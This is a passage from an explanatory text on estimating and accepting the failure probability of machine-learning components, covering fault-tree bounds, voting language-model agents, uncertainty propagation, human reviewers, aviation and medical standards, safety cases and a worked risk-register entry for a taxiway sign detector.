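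Engineers can calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure without knowing how the events depend on each other. The events under an AND gate cannot all happen together more often than the rarest of them happens, so the car's camera, radar and driver fail together in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. Under an OR gate, the upper bound is the sum of the probabilities. If a system fails when at least *k* of its parts fail, the upper bound is the sum of the parts' failure probabilities divided by *k*, because each system failure requires at least *k* part failures. For the sign detector, which fails if it misses at least 7 of its 12 images, this gives 12 × 0.1/7, or about 0.17. That is higher than the 0.1 that would result if the detector always missed either all 12 images or none.

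The failure probability calculated by assuming independence can be far below the ceiling. In another example from Butler and Finelli, three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli put the range at zero to about 1 per cent, and dividing by *k* = 2 lowers the upper limit to about 0.5 per cent. A system that meets its target even at the ceiling needs no argument about independence, but few redundant designs will do so.

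### When more agents help

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, combine several of these methods to estimate how often a group of language-model agents will fail. They first test each agent on each type of demand and calculate a range for its failure probability, using the HIP-LLM method. A Bayesian network then represents how the agents' failures lead to a system failure. For three agents that vote,

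$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

where *Φ* is the probability that at least two agents fail and *θ*ᵥ the probability that the voting step itself fails. A beta factor allows for causes shared by all three agents. Finally, they calculate the result at both ends of the agents' ranges and weight it by the operational profile.

The case study is a system that looks up a chemical's official hazard statements. Three fairly small models each read saved web pages for nine substances, ten times per substance. The estimates assume that 80 per cent of demands involve a substance with several hazard statements.

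| Configuration | Failures in tests | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

Voting protected the system from its weakest agent but was not clearly better than the best one. If the voting step failed on 5 per cent of demands, the calculated range would rise to 8.3–10.8 per cent, removing most of the advantage over Gemini. The only voted failure occurred when a call to Gemini was lost and one of the two remaining agents left out a statement. The network did not include this fallback to two agents. The evidence is thin because it covers only nine substances, and the ranges for the vote and the best agent overlap when each substance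 counts as a single case.

The beta factor also misses the dependence between the two weaker agents, Gemini and Qwen, whose failing together is the more likely way for the vote to fail. Tunctürk and colleagues define the shared part as a fraction of the best agent's failures, which are so rare that even a fraction of 100 per cent raises the upper estimate only from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent. If Gemini failed only on inputs where Qwen also failed, the vote would fail about 8 per cent of the time, as often as Gemini alone. Their failures never coincided in the tests, but chance could easily explain that, since Gemini failed on one substance and Qwen on three.

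With invented failure rates, their formulas show when a vote of three is worth having:

| Failure rates of the three agents | Share of failures with a common cause | Voting step fails | System fails | Best agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 0 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 25% | 0 | 4.1% | 10% |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 25% | 10% | 13.7% | 10% |
| 1%, 10%, 43% | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 1% |

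Voting helps if the agents are similarly good, fail on different inputs and have a reliable way to combine their answers. It makes the system worse if two weak agents can outvote a strong one, but it can still be sensible if the operator doesn't know which agent is best. When agents work in sequence, each new step can introduce an error. If each of five steps fails independently 2 per cent of the time, the chain fails 9.6 per cent of the time, unless later steps catch earlier errors. Voting among three copies of the last agent cannot correct a wrong document that all three receive from an earlier agent.

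### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

The inputs to a fault tree are themselves uncertain. The simplest approach is to calculate the result twice, with every input at the low end of its range and then at the high end. This gives valid limits as long as a less reliable component never makes the system safer. For the car, with failures independent again:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
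| Radar misses | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Driver too late | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.18 in a million | 45 in a million |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst, so this range may be too wide to be useful. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the engineer gives each input a probability distribution, then draws a value from each and calculates the result thousands of times. If each range in the table covers the middle 90 per cent of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90 per cent of the results lie between about 0.5 and 15 in a million.

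The simulation must also account for dependence between the uncertainties. If two cameras run the same software, they have the same unknown miss rate, so each round should use one draw for both. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. Separate draws give an average double-miss probability of 1 in 10,000, but a shared draw gives 1.8 in 10,000.

To find out which input matters most, the engineer varies one input at a time across its range and keeps the others at their best estimates. In the car example, the camera and radar inputs each change the result tenfold and the driver input changes it 2.5-fold, so data on drivers would narrow the range least. In the two-channel example, varying *p* from 0.0005 to 0.002 changes the result about fourfold, while varying *β* from 1 to 20 per cent changes it 18-fold. The team should therefore look for coincident failures before it refines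 the failure rate of either channel.

In a similar comparison, Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of substances with a single hazard statement vary between 5 and 35 per cent, which widened the range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the agents still accounted for 2.6 of those points, so more tests of the agents would narrow the range more than better records of use would.

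### Human reviewers

A person who checks a model's output is another component in the tree. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending cases to a reviewer when the agents disagree, though they did not test this. This reviewer never sees errors that all the agents agree on. If the agents are unanimously wrong on 20 of 1,000 tasks and disagree on another 100, a reviewer who settles 90 per cent of the disagreements correctly leaves 30 errors, made up of 10 from the disagreements and the 20 unanimous ones, which even a perfect reviewer would miss.

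A reviewer who sees every case can fail on the same inputs as the model. In the earlier screening example, the radiologist missed 25 per cent of the cancers that the software had missed. The same radiologist might miss only 10 per cent of all cancers, because most are easier to see. Using 10 per cent in the tree would underestimate the number of cancers that both miss by a factor of 2.5. The software can make the two sets of failures more dependent if radiologists look less carefully at scans it has marked as clear. Asking radiologists to record their opinion before they see the software's result removes that influence, but faint tumours remain hard for both to detect.

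The reviewers' failure probability should therefore be measured on the model's real errors, mixed into ordinary work without warning. A precise estimate requires many such errors. If reviewers miss 10 of 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 41 per cent. The workload should also be realistic, because a worsening model can send reviewers more cases and leave them less time for each.

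## Deciding what to accept when the probability is uncertain

A reviewer's failure rate has to go into the fault tree even if it could be anywhere from 13 to 41 per cent. Someone then has to approve, restrict or reject the system, based on the estimated failure probability and how much they trust that estimate.

### How doubt raises the failure probability

An assessor who claims that a detector fails at most once in 10,000 demands may be wrong, perhaps because the test left out an important condition. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, include this possibility in the failure probability itself. Let *y* be the claimed limit and *x* the assessor's doubt, meaning the probability that the true value is above *y*. If the assessor knows nothing else, the worst case is a component that fails with probability *y* if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false:

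$$\Pr(\text{failure on the next demand}) \le (1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

For an assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000, this gives a conservative figure of 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or about 1 failure in 20 demands. Almost all of it comes from the 5 per cent doubt, so lowering the claimed limit to 1 in a million would hardly change it.

To support a failure probability of 0.001 from the same limit of 0.0001, the assessor needs about 99.91 per cent confidence, which leaves a doubt of only 0.0009. A requirement of 1 in 100,000 would need more than 99.999 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

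The worst case is pessimistic, because nobody thinks a detector that has already found thousands of pedestrians might miss every pedestrian. If the assessor were certain that it fails at most once in 100 demands, the result would be 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, which meets the requirement of 0.001. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such limits but consider them harder to defend.

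A short test can achieve much of the same result. They point out that tests and operating experience rule out the high failure rates, and the effect is large. In this table, the assessor is again 95 per cent sure of a failure rate of 0.0001 before the test, and the other 5 per cent is assigned to whichever failure rate gives the worst result after it.

| Demands without failure | Highest probability of failure on the next demand |
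|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.00012 |

A component that fails on most demands would almost certainly fail at least once in the first ten. After 100 successes, the most damaging possibility left is a failure probability of about 1 in 100.

However, this works only for doubts that the test can address. Suppose 2 of the 5 percentage points represent the possibility that the test left out a kind of scene in which the detector always fails. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce that doubt. The team can still limit its effect by showing that such scenes make up at most 1 in 100 demands, in which case the doubt adds at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the probability of failure. Doubts about the test are therefore worth recording separately from doubts about the component.

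Milder assumptions also raise the estimate. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003, but is only 67 per cent confident that the true value is below 0.01. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is 0.01, more than three times the most likely value. This average is the probability of failure on the next demand. They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90 per cent confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but the average was 0.01.

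British safety regulation expects operators to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Bloomfield and colleagues propose a companion principle that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable. This would justify paying for tests and analysis even when they don't change the system. Neither principle is enough without a fixed limit, because the best available system for reading road signs might still miss too many stop signs.

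### Rules that work without a probability

Civil aviation requires more rigorous software development where a failure would be more severe, but sets no failure probability for the software. The best argument for this approach is the safety record of commercial aircraft, which nobody could have predicted from testing alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, attribute the record to assessors' strong initial confidence that the software contains no critical faults, or very few. Assessors then only need to use random testing to check for failures from the few faults that might remain. Few assessors could justify the same initial confidence in a learned component, which will probably retain some faults.

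The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), combines severity with probability for hardware, but for software it replaces probability with a *software control category*. The strictest category is for software that controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of safe intervention. Lower categories are for software with independent safeguards, or software that only informs an operator's decision. The category and the severity together determine how much analysis and testing the developers must do. If the worst outcome is death, autonomous software needs thorough safety testing and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, but software that only informs a decision needs no analysis of its detailed design and code.

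This classification is practical because a reviewer can see from the system's design who or what could intervene. But a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of fitted numbers, so analysing its code reveals little about when it will fail. The extra work has to go into data and testing.

The 2015 version of IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, requires manufacturers to assume that the software fails with probability 1 when they choose its safety class. They may count only safeguards outside the software. In the earlier screening example, software that marks cancers would then miss all 800 in 100,000 scans. If the radiologist misses 10 per cent of all cancers, 80 patients go undiagnosed, compared with 20 when the software works as estimated. The calculation needs no data about the model, and it shows how much depends on the radiologist. But the result is the same for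 a model that misses 10 per cent of cancers and one that misses 60 per cent, so it cannot help a hospital choose between them.

### The case for a number

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that leaving software out of the failure calculation can lead engineers to focus on the wrong part of the system. In his example, the system fails if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail, or if part C fails. B's failure rate is 1 in 100 and C's is 1 in 100,000. The third row of the table extends his example to the case where the software is assumed to always fail.

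| Assumed failure rate of A | A and B both fail | C fails | Where effort seems to belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹, practically never | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | A and B |
| 1, always | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | A and B, even more urgently |

Engineers who treat the software as practically perfect will try to improve C, but if A actually fails once in 100 times, A and B together cause ten times as many system failures as C. Ashmore notes that assuming an extremely high rate causes related problems. If A's true rate were 1 in 100,000, a better backup would hardly help, although the last row makes it look urgent. An estimate within a factor of ten would be good enough for this decision.

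For some conventional programs, such an estimate takes little computing time. Claiming at most one failure in a million with 99 per cent confidence requires 4.61 million successful tests. Ashmore's automated setup ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine would need about eight minutes. But his setup checked every answer against a formal specification, which a pedestrian detector does not have. Ashmore accepts that quantification will be impractical for many programs and that standards are therefore unlikely to demand it. He worries that engineers who only follow a standard will then miss opportunities to reduce risk.

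Pai wants both a level of rigour and a numerical limit for learned components in aircraft, and expects regulators to require both. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in guidance published in March 2024. Where a safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA asks applicants to choose performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode occurs. Applicants should then add a margin for the difference between performance on the development data and on new data, and analyse how later processing changes the result. If the design relies on redundant components, they should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

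EASA acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. Its error bounds describe an average over all inputs, which can hide a dangerous condition. It also excluded learned components from the highest criticality levels until the industry has more experience, so its support for numerical estimates does not extend to functions where a failure would be catastrophic.

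European rules for AI in aviation are still developing. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) lists a proposal for detailed specifications, published in November 2025, and a draft of the next guidance, published in June 2026. According to EASA's call for comments, the draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human end user present. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the 2025 proposal as initially limiting how critical an AI system's function may be and preventing safety-related systems from continuing to learn in use.

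The disagreement narrows once the required failure probability is clear. A team can test whether a sign detector misses at most 1 sign in 5,000, and a failed test would refute the claim, so a probability for this component adds information that a rigour level lacks. But nobody can test whether three neural networks keep an aircraft on the runway in all but one landing in a billion. A probability for that system would mostly restate the team's assumptions about how independently the networks fail, and approval would have to rest on safeguards whose reliability engineers can demonstrate by other means.

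### Joining partial evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It lets a team bring together evidence that can't be combined in a single calculation, such as test results, the history of the training data and the reasons for trusting a backup. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, supplements the older safety standards and calls for such an argument for AI components.

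*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building a safety case in six stages. The team defines the component's role in the system, then translates the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. It justifies the data, the training and the verification in turn, and finally shows that the component still meets its requirements inside the complete system. The team can return to an earlier stage because of results from a later one. If the model performs poorly in rain during verification, for example, the team may need to tighten the requirements and collect more images taken in rain.

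Paterson and colleagues distinguish a claim about safety from one about reliability, because safety depends on the setting. A car might correctly read a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, but misjudge where the sign applies and stop on the main carriageway. A test that counted correctly read signs would record this as a success. They developed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers, and not for language models.

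An argument that seems sound can still be wrong, so some safety cases record the reasons for doubting each claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call these reasons *defeaters*. One kind supports the opposite conclusion, such as a video of the detector missing a cyclist. Another weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as finding that test images also appeared in the training data. The team answers each defeater with new evidence, changes the claim, or leaves the doubt on record.

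Small doubts add up. If a case needs four claims to be true and the assessor has a 5 per cent doubt about each, the doubt about the whole case could be as high as 20 per cent. Two separate lines of evidence for the same claim reduce doubt. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that both mislead is only 0.25 per cent, provided their weaknesses are independent. Two analyses of the same flawed dataset are not independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and their co-authors regard methods for calculating overall confidence as a research topic and expect many teams to judge confidence qualitatively.

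Safety cases for advanced language models face the same difficulty, because their main claims are usually yes-or-no statements, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that decision-makers still have to ask how confident to be in such a claim, and proposes expressing that confidence as a probability. It also suggests how developers can decide which defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) to investigate first. For such a broad claim, the probability will depend mainly on expert judgement, which is prone to anchoring and overconfidence. The estimate is useful because it can show which doubts could change the decision.

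### What each safeguard changes

A safety case also has to show how the safeguards change the estimate. A *narrower operating domain* removes some demands. In the earlier car example, fog accounted for 7.2 of the 7.8 collisions per million encounters. If the car never drove in fog, the rate would fall to about 0.6 per million. If it failed to recognise fog one time in ten and kept driving, the rate would be about 1.3 per million. As the National Academies warn, the system that checks whether the car is inside its permitted domain may itself rely on a learned component that makes mistakes.

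A *monitor* reduces the share of a component's errors that reach the rest of the system, but doesn't change the component's error rate. One that catches 80 per cent of dangerous outputs cuts the hazard rate to a fifth. Engineers have to use real errors to measure the share a monitor catches. The National Academies explain that neural networks learn only the features they need for their training task, so an unfamiliar object may look familiar to a network if it differs in a feature the network didn't learn.

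A *fallback* determines what happens after the monitor raises an alarm. It can reduce severity as well as probability, for example by slowing the car until the camera has a clearer view. It can also create a hazard, so it needs its own entry in the risk analysis. Stopping, for instance, is usually safe in a car park but not in a motorway lane.

*Staged release* limits how many people a mistaken estimate can affect, although it doesn't change the probability or severity of each failure. Suppose a team expects 1 failure in 100,000 demands but the true rate is 1 in 1,000. A pilot project with 10,000 demands would produce about ten failures, enough to expose the error. A full release with a million demands over the same period would produce about 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional rating, raising it after a period of operation, and including the extra risk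 during that period in the analysis.

### A worked register entry

A *risk register* records each risk, its evidence and the decision about it. This entry is for the camera system that warns pilots of a No Entry sign. The severity and the limit come from the aircraft studies described earlier. The test results and the trial are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The component does not confirm a No Entry sign, so the pilots get no warning |
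| Unit | One daytime approach to a sign while taxiing |
| Severity | Minor, because the pilots are still expected to see the sign themselves |
| Limit | 0.0002 per sign |
| Probability range | 0 to 0.00015 with 95% confidence if all approaches are independent; up to about 0.0003 if approaches to the same sign have a correlation of 0.1 |
| Evidence | 20,000 recorded daytime approaches, ten to each of 2,000 signs, with no misses |
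| Main assumption | Approaches to the same sign are nearly independent, with a correlation below about 0.04 |
| Decision | Approve daytime use on 60 aircraft for 180 days and keep the system off at night; extend daytime use to the whole fleet if it misses at most 3 signs |
| Reassess if | The model, camera or confirmation rule changes; aircraft start using airports with different signs; two aircraft miss the same sign; pilots begin to rely on the warning; the trial ends |

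The system stays off at night because a separate test, planned in advance, produced one miss in 3,000 night-time approaches. That puts the upper confidence bound on the probability of a miss at about 0.0016, eight times the limit.

The daytime evidence meets the limit only if the main assumption holds, and the trial is a reasonable way to test it. With two daytime flights a day and two signs per flight, the 60 aircraft will pass about 43,200 signs during the trial. The operator can detect misses by comparing the warnings with the aircraft's recorded positions and a map of the signs. Even at the higher end of the range, the component would miss about 12 of these signs, and each miss would matter only if the pilots also overlooked the sign.

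The threshold of three misses makes a mistaken extension unlikely. A component whose failure probability is exactly at the permitted limit would miss about nine signs on average and have a 3 per cent chance of missing three or fewer. One with a tenth of that probability would pass about 99 per cent of the time. These figures are also valid only if misses are independent, so two misses at the same sign require reassessment even if the total stays below the threshold.

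False warnings need a separate entry, with their own unit and severity. The same evidence would not justify a trial if a missed sign could cause a catastrophe, since 20,000 successes provide almost no evidence that the failure probability is below a limit of one in a billion. The decision therefore depends on the minor rating as much as on the test results. If pilots came to rely on the warning, a missed sign might no longer be minor, in which case the limit of 0.0002 would no longer apply.
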